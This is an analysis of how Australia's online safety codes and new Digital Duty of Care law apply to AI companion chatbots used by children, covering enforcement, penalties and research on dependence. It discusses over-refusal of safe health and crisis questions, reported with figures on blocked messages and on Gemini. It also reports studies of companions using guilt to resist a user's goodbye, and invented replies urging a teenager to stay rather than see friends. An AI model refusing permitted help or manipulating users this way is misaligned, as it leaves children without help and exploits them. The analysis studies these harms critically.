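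An approved researcher would have to work for an Australian university and meet any other conditions in the rules. The research would need approval from an ethics committee and would have to be of a kind the rules class as in the public interest. None of the organisations behind the three campaign tests would qualify, and neither would an overseas psychiatrist such as Clark. They could still test chatbots, but without the draft's protection against lawsuits or its right to override terms of use. The Australian Government's *govt response to the independent review online safety act 2021* promised to support the work of "expert researchers". The draft is a narrow reading of that promise, given who has done the testing so far.

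Two other powers in the draft could be more useful than false identities. eSafety could require a provider to report its performance against "specified standards, benchmarks or other metrics". It could therefore design one set of test conversations, require every large companion provider to run it, and compare the results. Companies would have an incentive to train their models on a test they had seen, so eSafety would need to keep some conversations secret and run those itself. The draft would also let eSafety demand documents and question people on oath about compliance, which could reveal internal tests that a company had chosen not to mention.

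Parliament very probably kept the provisions on assumed identities and research data. The contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) show that both were still among the bill's key provisions when the committee examined it, after the House of Representatives had amended it. The government then made a deal with the Greens to pass the bill. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports changes that included a right to sue platforms, but none to these powers. The final wording may differ from the September draft on details such as who can become an approved researcher.

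The timing of eSafety's new testing powers limits their value for the present codes. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported that the first powers under the Act, against apps that generate fake nude images, were in effect by early December. Under the September draft, the testing powers would start a year after the Act received Royal Assent, in late 2027. The draft would repeal the provisions on industry codes and standards on the same day. If the final Act keeps that timetable, eSafety will get its new powers to test chatbots on the day the codes that now govern them lose their legal basis.

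### Refusals that leave a child without help

A test that counts only harmful replies will give a perfect score to a chatbot that refuses everything. A 15-year-old might ask how contraception works or whether a doctor will tell their parents about an appointment. Another might tell a companion that they want to die. An app that blocks these messages avoids restricted material but leaves the child without an answer. Researchers call refusing a safe request a false refusal or over-refusal.

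A filter with a low error rate can still wrongly block many messages, because harmless messages vastly outnumber those that would lead to restricted material. Suppose teenagers send an app 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 would lead to restricted material. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest blocks 95 messages correctly and 999 wrongly. If the company tightens the filter so that it catches 99 per cent but wrongly blocks 5 per cent, it blocks four more messages correctly and about 4,000 more wrongly.

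To check whether a chatbot refuses unsafe requests but still answers safe ones, testers can pair each unsafe request with a safe one that uses similar words. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) does this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A version for the Australian codes might pair a request for encouragement to starve with a question about how doctors treat anorexia, both written as a teenager would ask them.

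McBain and colleagues (2025) found evidence of over-refusal on suicide, where it may matter most. Clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions directly, and the researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for basic statistics. The test did not use teenage personas, and the models are now old, but repeated runs like these can reveal excessive caution as well as harmful replies.

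In a crisis, how the chatbot refuses also matters. Bluntly saying that the topic is not allowed is very different from declining to discuss methods while offering sympathy and a helpline. A scoring rule should therefore distinguish between a bare refusal, a refusal with help and a useful answer. Brewster and colleagues came close to this by asking whether replies were appropriate. By that measure, an evasive companion could fail without producing anything harmful.

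The codes give companies little reason to worry about false refusals, because blocking a question about contraception doesn't breach them. Critics of such laws stress the risk of false refusals. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from beneficial tools. After the Australian law passed, the United States and the Australian opposition warned that it would lead to censorship of lawful speech, according to AsiaOne's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

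Parliament seems to have recognised part of the problem. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), published a week before the final vote, explained that the bill had been amended to list material that platforms have no obligation to suppress. The list includes material related to public health and harm reduction, so it should be lawful for a chatbot to give a teenager sound advice on safer sex. The exclusion removes a reason to block such advice but does not oblige companies to provide it, and a filter that cannot distinguish advice from erotica will still block both.

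eSafety could correct some of this through the reports it requires. If it asked each provider for its rate of false refusals on a fixed set of health and crisis questions, alongside its rate of harmful replies, a company could no longer improve its results simply by refusing more.

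## From breach to penalty: enforcement against companion providers

eSafety has announced no penalty against an AI companion provider for breaching a code or standard. By late November 2026 it had published three actions under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, and none of them named a companion or a general-purpose chatbot. Evidence that a companion breaks the rules only starts a process of several steps, and a civil penalty requires a court order.

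### From complaint to court

Anyone living in Australia can complain to eSafety that a provider has breached a code or standard. eSafety can also start an investigation itself, using news reports, research or a company's compliance reports. According to eSafety's guidance, its staff may also test whether a service has an age check or a way to complain.

If a problem looks easy to fix, eSafety may simply ask the provider to fix it. In a formal investigation, it can compel anyone to answer questions or hand over documents, and refusal can lead to criminal or civil penalties. A companion company could have to hand over test results, filter settings and the hidden instructions behind a character. The Commissioner or a delegate then decides whether the provider has breached the rules.

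If a provider breaches the rules, eSafety can choose from several measures and doesn't have to try them all. A formal warning records the breach but doesn't require the provider to do anything. A direction to comply is a binding order to follow a code. An enforceable undertaking is a provider's promise to take particular steps, which a court can enforce. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. eSafety can also demand a stated sum through an infringement notice without going to court, and can seek a civil penalty if the provider doesn't pay.

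Some of these measures work differently for codes and standards:

| Measure | Breach of a code | Breach of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | Section 144 | Section 147 |
| Direction to comply | Section 143(1) | Not available |
| Enforceable undertaking | Section 164 | Section 164 |
| Injunction | Section 165, once the provider disobeys a direction | Section 165, for the breach itself |
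| Civil penalty | Section 143(2), for disobeying a direction | Section 146(1), for the breach itself |
| Court order to stop providing the service | Sections 156 to 159, after disobeying directions at least twice in 12 months | Same sections, after at least two breaches in 12 months |

Suppose Rosewood, the invented romance app, lets teenagers write explicit scenes without an age check. That breaches the code, but eSafety cannot seek a penalty until it has directed the company to comply. If the company installs a working check by the deadline, it pays no penalty for the months it went without one. If Rosewood also has no system to stop characters written as 14-year-olds from taking part in sexual role-play, it is probably breaching the Unlawful Material Standard, and eSafety can go to court without first issuing a direction.

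This gives a company a financial reason to delay complying with a code. If an age check would cost Rosewood A$100,000 a month in lost subscriptions and eSafety took eight months to issue a direction, Rosewood would keep A$800,000 by waiting. Under a standard, a 50 per cent chance of a A$2 million penalty would outweigh that gain.

There is still a good argument for the extra step of issuing a direction first. The codes require "reasonable" measures and give no figure for a "very low" likelihood of restricted outputs, so a company can breach them while trying to comply. A direction tells the company what eSafety considers inadequate before it faces a financial penalty. It probably also reduces the pressure to block every borderline love scene. The argument is much weaker for a company that has no age check and ignores eSafety's emails.

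### How the maximum reaches A$49.5 million

The Online Safety Act sets the maximum in penalty units, whose dollar value the government raises from time to time. An individual who disobeys a direction or breaches a standard faces up to 30,000 units, and a court can order a company to pay five times as much. At the December 2025 value of A$330 a unit:

- 30,000 × A$330 = A$9.9 million for an individual
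- A$9.9 million × 5 = A$49.5 million for a company

The A$54.6 million maximum reported in July 2026 implies a penalty unit of A$364. The unit value that applies normally depends on the date of the breach. For a code, that is the date the provider disobeys the direction.

The maximum penalty applies to each contravention. eSafety's public register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, lists seven alleged failures in the case against Telegram. If a court found one contravention for each, the maximum would total A$346.5 million even at the lower unit value. The actual penalty would probably be far smaller, because courts aim to deter further breaches and take account of overlap between the contraventions.

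A maximum penalty of A$49.5 million or A$54.6 million means little in practice for a small companion company. Nomi reported a total staff of seven, and a far smaller penalty could close a business of that size. Whether eSafety can collect a penalty matters more than which maximum applies.

### What eSafety has done since 9 March 2026

eSafety first enforced the Age-Restricted Material Codes against a "nudify" service, which uses AI to turn photos of real people into fake nude or sexual images. According to eSafety (2026), the service was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March. eSafety contacted its Argentina-based provider soon after the codes took effect but received no reply. On 19 May Commissioner Julie Inman Grant issued a direction, and eSafety gave the provider 14 days to comply.

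eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) identifies two breaches. The provider had no adequate age check before users could generate pornography, and none before they could view it. The notice places the service in the high impact generative AI category with a Tier 1 risk profile, the same classification that an explicit companion app would receive.

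The provider had 30 days to ask eSafety to reconsider and 28 days to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Both periods were longer than the time the provider had to comply.

In a second notice with the same title, dated 16 June, eSafety found breaches of the same two clauses and set a deadline of 16 July. Both notices require the provider to comply with the whole code, not just the clauses it breached. Read literally, they mean that a company that installed an age check but later breached another part of the code would be disobeying the direction, and eSafety could seek a penalty without issuing a new direction.

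The register also lists an action on 6 November under the code for messaging, dating and gaming services. The provider had not done its risk assessments or given eSafety information about its risk profile when asked. eSafety withheld the provider's name on public safety grounds, and the entry does not describe the service. The code exempts most such services from a general risk assessment but still requires them to assess a companion feature, so the case could involve a companion feature or a less common kind of service that is not exempt.

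| Date in 2026 | Service | Rules | Action and alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Unnamed nudify service | Age-Restricted Material Code | Direction to comply: no adequate age checks |
| 16 June | Unnamed AI service | Same code | Direction to comply: no adequate age checks |
| 29 July | Telegram | Unlawful Material Standard | Penalty case: failure to deal with pro-terror material |
| 19 August | Roblox | Unlawful Material Standard | Undertaking on adult contact with children, private accounts and reporting tools |
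| 6 November | Unnamed service | Age-Restricted Material Code | Action over missing risk assessments and information |

The register lists no action against any mainstream chatbot, including over images that chatbots such as Grok generated. It also records no penalty in any of these five cases.

In all three actions under the codes, eSafety could establish the failures without judging what a model generates. An investigator can see in a few minutes that a site has no age check, and a company either produces a risk assessment or doesn't. Proving that a companion's filters are inadequate could take thousands of test conversations. Starting with the easier cases is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but it means eSafety has not yet shown publicly how good a companion's filters have to be.

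The lack of action against companion providers does not prove that they comply. The register covers published actions, so informal requests and unfinished investigations may not appear in it. Some providers withdrew or restricted access before eSafety took enforcement action. Others may have avoided action because the codes' first six months were more lenient.

### How long a case takes

eSafety got its quickest result from a formal warning, issued on 2 September 2025 to a UK company that ran three nudify services. People had used the services to generate child sexual exploitation material in Australian schools. eSafety (2025) classed each service as high impact generative AI under the Unlawful Material Standard. According to the register, the company had failed to disrupt and deter such material and had failed to give Australian users information about the Commissioner.

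The three services had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* records that the company had restricted access for Australians by 27 November. This took 86 days, without a court case or penalty. Because the rules came from a standard, eSafety could have sought a penalty straight away if the company had refused.

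The services later relaunched under a new owner with compulsory age checks. This is only a partial success, because age checks stop a 15-year-old from using the services but don't protect one whose photo an adult uploads. The new owner must still prevent the services from generating child sexual exploitation material, whoever the user is.

A contested case takes longer. eSafety sued Telegram in July 2026, 19 months after the standard for messaging services took effect. The Commissioner alleges that Australian users reported 12 examples of serious unlawful material, including three items already verified as pro-terror, and that Telegram failed to remove ten of the 12 within seven days (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*).

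By November the case had not reached trial, and the allegations remain unproven. The court had granted pseudonyms to two proposed witnesses, their employer and its chief executive, partly for their safety. It had also imposed a ten-year ban on publishing anything that could identify them.

eSafety's case against Telegram suggests how it might build one against a companion provider. eSafety is using a small number of reported posts to argue that Telegram's systems were inadequate. Investigators could report 12 sexual replies to a companion's provider and record what it did about each. That would test how the provider handles reports without requiring an estimate of how often its chatbot fails. A court can look at a post on Telegram, but a companion provider might argue that its chatbot no longer gives the reply in the transcript, so eSafety would need testers who could explain exactly how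 they obtained it.

A company can also delay a penalty for years by challenging the regulator's right to demand information. eSafety sent Twitter a transparency notice about child sexual exploitation in February 2023. The next month Twitter merged into X Corp, which argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. eSafety began a penalty case that December, but the court paused it while X Corp pursued its challenge. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that X Corp lost again on appeal and had to pay eSafety's costs. In late February 2026, three years after the notice, eSafety still listed the penalty case as open. A 2026 Federal Court judgment that cites the appeal granted relief over a transparency notice, so the dispute may since have ended.

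### Companies with no assets in Australia

X Corp hired lawyers and appeared in court, but the Argentina-based nudify provider did not answer eSafety's messages. The rules apply to foreign companies that serve Australians, and a court can decide a case against a company that never appears, but collecting the penalty is harder. If the company has no money, staff or property in Australia, eSafety would need help from a court abroad, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

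Many companion providers could be in this position. A small team can rent a model, put an app online and take subscriptions from Australians without opening an office in the country. The threat of a penalty still deters a company that expects to raise money, sell itself or expand in Australia, but it has less effect on an anonymous operator who can close one site and open another.

Even a large company can refuse to pay, as X Corp and Telegram did when eSafety fined them over transparency notices.

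eSafety can also ask the Federal Court to order a provider to stop serving Australians. The provider must have breached a civil penalty provision at least twice in the previous 12 months, and the service must pose a significant risk to community safety. eSafety says it would usually seek such an order only if the breaches were continuous and apparently wilful. A companion provider that had only breached a code would first have to disobey directions twice. If it ignored those directions, it might ignore the court as well.

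For most providers, blocking Australian users is the cheapest response. A 2024 case suggests that eSafety may not be able to demand more. eSafety had ordered X to remove violent material and argued that hiding it only from Australians was not a reasonable step. The judge rejected that argument, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case*, and eSafety later dropped the case. Companion providers are in a slightly different position, because the codes aim to protect children in Australia, not to remove material worldwide. A block achieves that aim, except for children who use a VPN, but it also takes the companion away from Australian adults.

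eSafety may also have to restart enforcement when an app changes owner. The court in the X Corp appeal confirmed that a company can inherit the duty to answer a notice through a merger. But Character.AI is selling its app and models through a bankruptcy court, and the buyer of a company's assets does not usually become the same legal entity. If eSafety had directed Character.AI to comply with a code, it would probably need to issue a new direction to the buyer. A small operator could exploit this by moving its app to another company each time it received a direction.

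### Pressure through app stores and search engines

Apple and Google have Australian customers and revenue, so eSafety can enforce rules against them much more easily. App stores and search engines have their own duties under the codes. Search engines have had to check the ages of logged-in users since 27 June 2026, and app stores have had to check users' ages for apps rated 18+ since 9 September. Under the separate code on unlawful material, app stores must also notify eSafety when they remove apps.

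These duties can keep a child away from a companion, but they have gaps. An app store's check on 18+ apps doesn't cover a companion rated 13+, and a search engine's check doesn't stop a child who already has the companion's web address. Neither the app store nor the search engine is responsible for testing what the chatbot generates, so only the companion's provider has a duty to control its replies.

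eSafety can also try to have a service removed from search results. In May it warned that it might send delisting notices to search engines if the Argentina-based provider did not comply. It did not specify the legal basis. The Act's general powers to make a search engine delete a link, or an app store remove an app, concern class 1 material, the kind that the Classification Board would refuse to classify. A companion that generated sexual descriptions of children could fall within those powers. One that wrote explicit scenes between adults and let teenagers read them generally would not, because that material is class 2.

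Parliament has closed this gap for nudify services. Telecompaper reported in early December that, under the duty of care law, eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites mainly used or designed to generate fake nude images. The new powers would reach the kind of service in the May case but not most companions, because a romance companion that can also produce a nude picture is unlikely to meet the test of main use or design.

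eSafety does not appear to have used app stores or search engines against a companion, and its register lists no enforcement action against either kind of company. Removal from a store would probably hurt a companion that depends on its phone app, because new users could not find it and existing users might stop receiving updates. It would do less to one that people use through a website. It would also usually leave the app on phones that already have it, so a teenager in the middle of a months-long relationship with a character could continue.

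### The amendment on flawed consultation

eSafety can enforce a code only if the code is valid. A provider facing a penalty could argue that the industry associations or eSafety did not consult properly, as the Act requires, and that the provider therefore had no valid rule to break. In October 2026 the duty of care bill reportedly gained an amendment that protects existing codes from invalidity on these grounds.

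The likely prompt, judging by timing and subject, is the X Corp ruling of August 2026. X Corp argued that the standard for messaging services did not apply to it and that the Commissioner had failed to consult it properly about a late change. Her barrister replied that X Corp had had plenty of time to object, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Elon Musk's X scores court win on online safety rules*. After the ruling, eSafety's spokeswoman stressed that X Corp's attempt to invalidate the whole standard had failed. That was generous, because the court had not needed to decide the point and another company could have raised it again.

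A companion provider could have made a similar argument against the chatbot codes. The associations strengthened the measures on companions months after public comments had closed, so the public arguably never had a proper chance to comment on the rules that now bind providers. That argument might well have failed, since consultation would be pointless if nobody could change a draft afterwards. But the X Corp dispute over a transparency notice shows how long a company can delay a penalty even when its argument eventually fails.

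If the amendment works as reported, it removes that way of delaying a case. A provider could still argue that eSafety had put its service in the wrong category or misjudged what steps were reasonable. The amendment also leaves intact the part of the X Corp ruling on which services a standard covers.

Critics could fairly object that Parliament has excused the regulator and the industry associations from following the Act's own rules. The associations represent companies, so consultation was the main chance for adults who use companions to comment on the codes. The government can reasonably answer that providers had time to prepare, because eSafety registered the chatbot codes six months before they took effect. But that notice does not help users who might have objected to the rules before they became binding.

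The protection may not matter for long if the codes lose their legal basis in late 2027, as the September draft of the duty of care bill proposed. A penalty case over a direction issued now could still be in court then.

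## Emotional dependence and the Digital Duty of Care Act

An AI companion that tells a 14-year-old nobody else will ever love her does not breach the codes now in force, because they restrict only certain kinds of material. A clause in the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026, which Parliament passed on 25 November, adds chatbots that foster a child's emotional dependence to the harms that online services must protect children from. eSafety will probably be unable to enforce it until late 2027.

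### How the clause entered the bill

Communications Minister Anika Wells introduced the bill on 15 October (Faisal, 2026, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, later proposed the clause on chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the government supported her amendment, which widened the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct. The night before the House voted on 28 October, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament.

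A Senate committee reported on the bill on 20 November. Its report deals separately with disputes over three items in proposed section 25E, which lists material and conduct harmful to children, and a dispute over whether the central duty in proposed section 26 is clear enough. The government still lacked the votes to pass the bill in the Senate, and won the Greens' support by adding a right for users to sue. Faisal gives the final votes as 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House.

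The amendment adds an item to a list of harms that providers must take reasonable action against. Telecompaper notes that it doesn't prohibit children from using chatbots, and it doesn't prohibit intimacy as such. Some coverage nevertheless described the clause as a ban, as in the TechRadar headline *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

### What the words cover

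Under the clause, an AI chatbot's "material or conduct" is harmful if it both simulates emotional intimacy and "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place ...". Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, quotes these words from the version the House passed. The Senate later amended the bill, but none of the reported changes concerned this clause.

**Simulating emotional intimacy** means more than being polite or kind. A character that says it loves the child, misses her or has told her a secret it has told no one else is clearly simulating intimacy. An assistant that says it is sorry to hear about a bad day probably isn't, since a stranger might say the same. The clause doesn't require the child to be deceived, so a label saying "this is an AI" would not take the chatbot outside it.

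**Encouraging or fostering dependence** covers two things. A chatbot encourages dependence when it urges the child to rely on it, which can be seen in a single message. It can foster dependence without urging the child at all, through months of replies that are each harmless on their own. The word "conduct" supports this reading because it suggests a pattern of behaviour. Neither verb obviously requires the company to have intended the result. It is less clear whether the child must become dependent. "Encourages" suggests not, while "fosters" could mean either that dependence grew or that the chatbot tended to make it grow.

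**In place of human relationships** is the narrowest part of the clause and the hardest to prove. A teenager who talks to a character every night and also sees her friends may depend on it without using it to replace people. The provider usually knows only what she types, so it can't easily tell her from a teenager who has stopped seeing anyone. If a child had no friends to begin with, a company could argue that its chatbot replaced nothing. A court would then have to decide whether the clause protects only existing relationships or also those the child might have formed.

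The clause applies only when a product both simulates intimacy and fosters dependence. A homework app that punishes a child for missing a day may foster dependence, but it falls outside the clause because it doesn't simulate intimacy. A character that declares its love in the last chapter of a story may also fall outside it, since the story simulates intimacy without necessarily fostering dependence. An assistant that does both with a child is covered, because the clause isn't limited to products sold as companions.

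### Three invented exchanges

Suppose Rosewood, the invented romance app, keeps its teenage users but removes explicit scenes from their version. The teenagers' conversations with the app contain none of the five kinds of material the codes restrict.

| Exchange | Simulates intimacy | Encourages or fosters dependence | In place of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, 14, has failed a maths test. Her character is sympathetic, recalls that her sister helped her last time and suggests asking again. | Slightly | No | No |
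| Sam, 15, is leaving to meet friends. His character says the evening will be empty, his friends don't know him as she does, and he should stay. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priya, 16, prefers her character to anyone at school. He says he loves talking to her too and will always be there. | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

Mia's character uses its memory of her life to direct her back to a person. If a company responded to the clause by deleting all memories, its characters could no longer give replies like this one.

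Sam's exchange meets every part of the clause. It also resembles the controlling replies that some children reported in eSafety's survey. But a single reply probably wouldn't put Rosewood in breach, because the duty concerns what the company does about the risk. eSafety would have a strong case if Rosewood had instructed its characters to pressure users to stay whenever they said goodbye, or had seen this pattern in its own data and done nothing about it.

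Priya's case is the difficult one because the character doesn't criticise anyone at school, and people expect a fond reply to a fond message in a romance. But Priya has just said she prefers the chatbot to people, and the character has accepted this warmly. If it gives similar answers every night for three months, and the app messages her whenever she stays away, the pattern looks much more like fostering dependence than any single reply does. A grader who sees only this exchange could reasonably pass it.

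Rosewood could easily change the character's reply so that it stays affectionate but also asks whether anything happened at school. This would not guarantee compliance, but it would make it harder to argue that the chatbot was encouraging Priya to replace people with it.

### What the duty requires

According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), online services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". Faisal adds that they must do so only as far as reasonably practicable. The duty covers social media, messaging, games, search engines, app stores, hosting, and services that generate material with AI. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that providers also have specific obligations to protect under-18s from harmful material.

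"Reasonably practicable" is a familiar phrase in Australian workplace safety law, where employers must weigh how likely an injury is, how serious it would be, what they knew or should have known, and what could have prevented it. They can rely on cost only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Proposed section 26A of the bill has its own list of factors, and the Senate committee heard arguments about the place of privacy and cost on that list. A court would start from the list, but the workplace cases give some idea of how it might reason.

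Rosewood would struggle to justify not rewriting the instructions behind its characters, because doing so is cheap and directly reduces the risk. It could also run a classifier to detect replies that disparage a teenager's friends or discourage the teenager from ending a chat. The test probably doesn't require Rosewood to pay staff to read every teenager's chats, since that would cost far more and invade the privacy of the children it was meant to protect.

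The Act makes risk assessments annual. Information Age reported that, according to Wells, they must include "addictive tools". The codes require the provider of a stand-alone companion to reassess its risk only when a change would move it into a higher tier. A yearly assessment can catch slower changes, such as a rise in the number of teenagers who talk to one character for hours a night. It will be useful only if providers measure this kind of use, which they may prefer not to do.

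eSafety can also use remedial directions, which are orders to take particular steps to correct a breach or prevent another. These resemble directions to comply with a code, with one important difference. The reported fines apply to breaches of the duty itself, so a company would no longer have a free period before its first direction.

The maximum penalty is A$109 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. The fixed sum matches the new maximum for breaching the social media minimum age and is twice the maximum under the codes. It is consistent with the A$364 penalty unit that the law firm Lander & Rogers used in its analysis of the September draft.

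If the higher of the two limits applies, as the Greens' references to multi-billion-dollar penalties imply, the percentage matters only for a company with global revenue above about A$2.18 billion. A company with revenue of A$100 billion would face a penalty of up to A$5 billion. Rosewood, with revenue of perhaps A$4 million a year, would face a maximum penalty of 27 times its revenue. Such a penalty is unrealistic for a business of that size, and collecting any penalty from a small foreign company would still be a problem.

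### The right to sue

The Greens' amendment lets people seek damages from a provider without waiting for eSafety to act. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) links the right to recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content. Taylor's report of 2 December said Australians could have the right "soon", so it had apparently not yet started.

The word "recognised" matters because Australian courts have long distinguished a recognised psychiatric illness, such as a depressive disorder, from grief or distress. If they read the new right the same way, Priya's parents could not recover damages just because she was lonely or spent too much time on Rosewood. They would need a diagnosis and proof that the company had breached its duty and that the breach caused the illness.

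Rosewood stores the conversations, so a court could see exactly what the character told Priya over three months, which is an advantage over a case about a social media feed. But the court couldn't tell from the transcripts whether the character made her ill or she was already unwell and turned to it for comfort, because the record would look much the same either way.

Private claims may still matter more than penalties for some companies. A family only has to prove what a chatbot did to one child, not how often it fails across thousands of conversations. But families, like eSafety, may find that the company has no money in Australia.

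### When it takes effect

The Act must have received Royal Assent between 25 November and early December 2026, because its first powers, which cover fake nude images, were in effect by then. Under the September draft, the duty would start 12 months after assent. If Parliament kept that interval, the clause on dependence will become enforceable in late November or early December 2027.

The Parliament of Australia draft would remove the legal basis for the codes and standards on the same day. When the Senate passed the bill, Information Age reported that the new law supersedes industry codes. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, says it would also remove the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Until then, October's amendment on flawed consultation protects the codes.

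The change removes the detailed rules along with the old gaps. Rosewood can read in the codes that a Tier 1 service has to check ages. Under the duty, it would have to work out what action is appropriate, unless new rules or guidance specify this. Companies that already run age checks and filters will probably keep them. Once most companies in an industry have a safeguard, a competitor would find it hard to argue that the safeguard isn't practicable.

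For about a year, the clause will do nothing for children who use companions now. Providers could already stop their characters from pleading with children to stay, but the clause does not yet require them to.

### Memory, personas and messages that invite the user back

Apart from the clause on intimacy, the law regulates what the Senate committee's report calls "design features with negative behavioural impacts". Lander & Rogers singled out recommender systems among the features covered by the September draft. Information Age described tools that let users control their exposure to algorithmic feeds and opt out of addictive features. These rules address social networks that choose which posts to show next, whereas AI companions have no posts to choose from and retain users in other ways.

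| Companion feature | Nearest social media feature | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested characters | Recommended accounts or videos | Probably a recommender system |
| Memory of earlier chats | Personalisation of a feed | Doubtful, because it shapes new replies instead of selecting material |
| A persona with feelings | None | Probably not covered by a rule on feeds |
| Messages that invite the user back | Notifications | Depends on how the rule defines them |
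| Replies that resist a goodbye | None | Best covered by the intimacy clause |

An AI companion uses what it remembers about a person to generate new material, while a recommender system uses similar information to select from existing material. The companion's use of memory could affect a teenager at least as strongly, but a rule about selecting or ranking material would not cover it.

The committee's report distinguishes features deemed to have negative behavioural impacts from harmful design more broadly. If the Act also has a general test, eSafety could argue that a companion's memory or persona meets it without being on the list of deemed features. The annual risk assessment could also capture these features, since a provider would find it hard to explain why a character that users talk to every night was not among its "addictive tools".

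An opt-out also suits feeds better than companions. A teenager who switches off a recommended feed still sees her friends' posts. If Priya switches off her character's memory, he forgets her name and everything she has told him, which may feel to her like losing him. The children most attached to a character are therefore the least likely to opt out. A default setting would protect them better. For example, Rosewood could by default let characters remember a teenager's interests but not use those memories in messages asking her to return.

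The intimacy clause partly makes up for these gaps because it depends on how the chatbot affects the child's relationships, not on a list of features. Memory, a persona and late-night messages can all be evidence of that effect.

### What the evidence shows about dependence

Research supports the concern behind the clause more strongly than any precise estimate of how many children become dependent. Much of the best evidence comes from adults, and most studies of minors rely on self-reports collected at one point in time.

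Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. A third had discussed something serious or important with a companion instead of a person, and 31 per cent found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. These findings help show whether teenagers use companions "in place of human relationships", but choosing a chatbot for one conversation does not necessarily mean giving up friends, and 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with companions.

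The 72 per cent figure is nine times the 8 per cent that Herbert and colleagues found in Australia. National differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The American survey left out children under 13, and its description of digital friends or characters was broad enough that teenagers could count personal chats with a general assistant.

*I Am Here for You*, an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), comes closest to isolating the effect of simulated intimacy. They showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot helping with an everyday social problem. One version spoke warmly in the first person and expressed commitment, while the other made clear it was not human. Children were more likely than their parents to prefer the warm version. The children also felt closer to it and trusted it more, though they rated the two about equally helpful. Children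 who preferred the warm version reported, on average, more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and peers than the other children.

This suggests a company can make a chatbot less intimate without making it less useful. The experiment measured reactions to a written conversation, not dependence after months of use, so it can't establish how much harm the warm style does.

Whether dependence on AI causes poor mental health or results from it matters for the law. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang and colleagues surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, starting with 3,843 of them. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17 to 24 per cent. Mental health problems at the first survey predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The study concerned AI in general and predates many of today's companions. Still, it gives reason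 not to treat a link between heavy use and poor mental health as proof that the chatbot caused the harm. A vulnerable child may need more protection even if the chatbot did not cause the original problem.

The largest relevant trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavier users may have differed from the start. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than among the children regulators are worried about.

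There is stronger evidence that certain replies keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps. In 37 per cent of them, the companion replied with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is high partly because most people who say goodbye leave, so the baseline is low. The experiments also measured minutes and messages, not dependence. But they show that the reply itself changes users' behaviour, and providers can change how their companions reply.

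The most detailed accounts from teenagers come from Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots*, by Namvarpour and colleagues, analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using Character.AI for comfort or entertainment, and some described trying and failing to stop, and losing sleep or friends. Teenagers who post about such problems are not typical users, so the study can describe what dependence looks like but not how common it is.

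Measuring emotional dependence on AI companions among Australian children would take a large study. Only 4 per cent of the children in eSafety's survey, or about 78, had used a companion in the previous four weeks. A study of that many users would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation with loneliness only if the correlation were about 0.31 or stronger. A study of 400 users would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.14, but researchers would have to contact roughly 10,000 children to find that many users in a random sample. They would then need to survey the same children again to learn whether loneliness or companion use came first.

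### California and China

Other governments' rules on the same problem differ most in whether they regulate the relationship between user and chatbot. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, treats "emotional and relational harms" as a separate subject and examines two bills from the state's last session. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states by August 2026.

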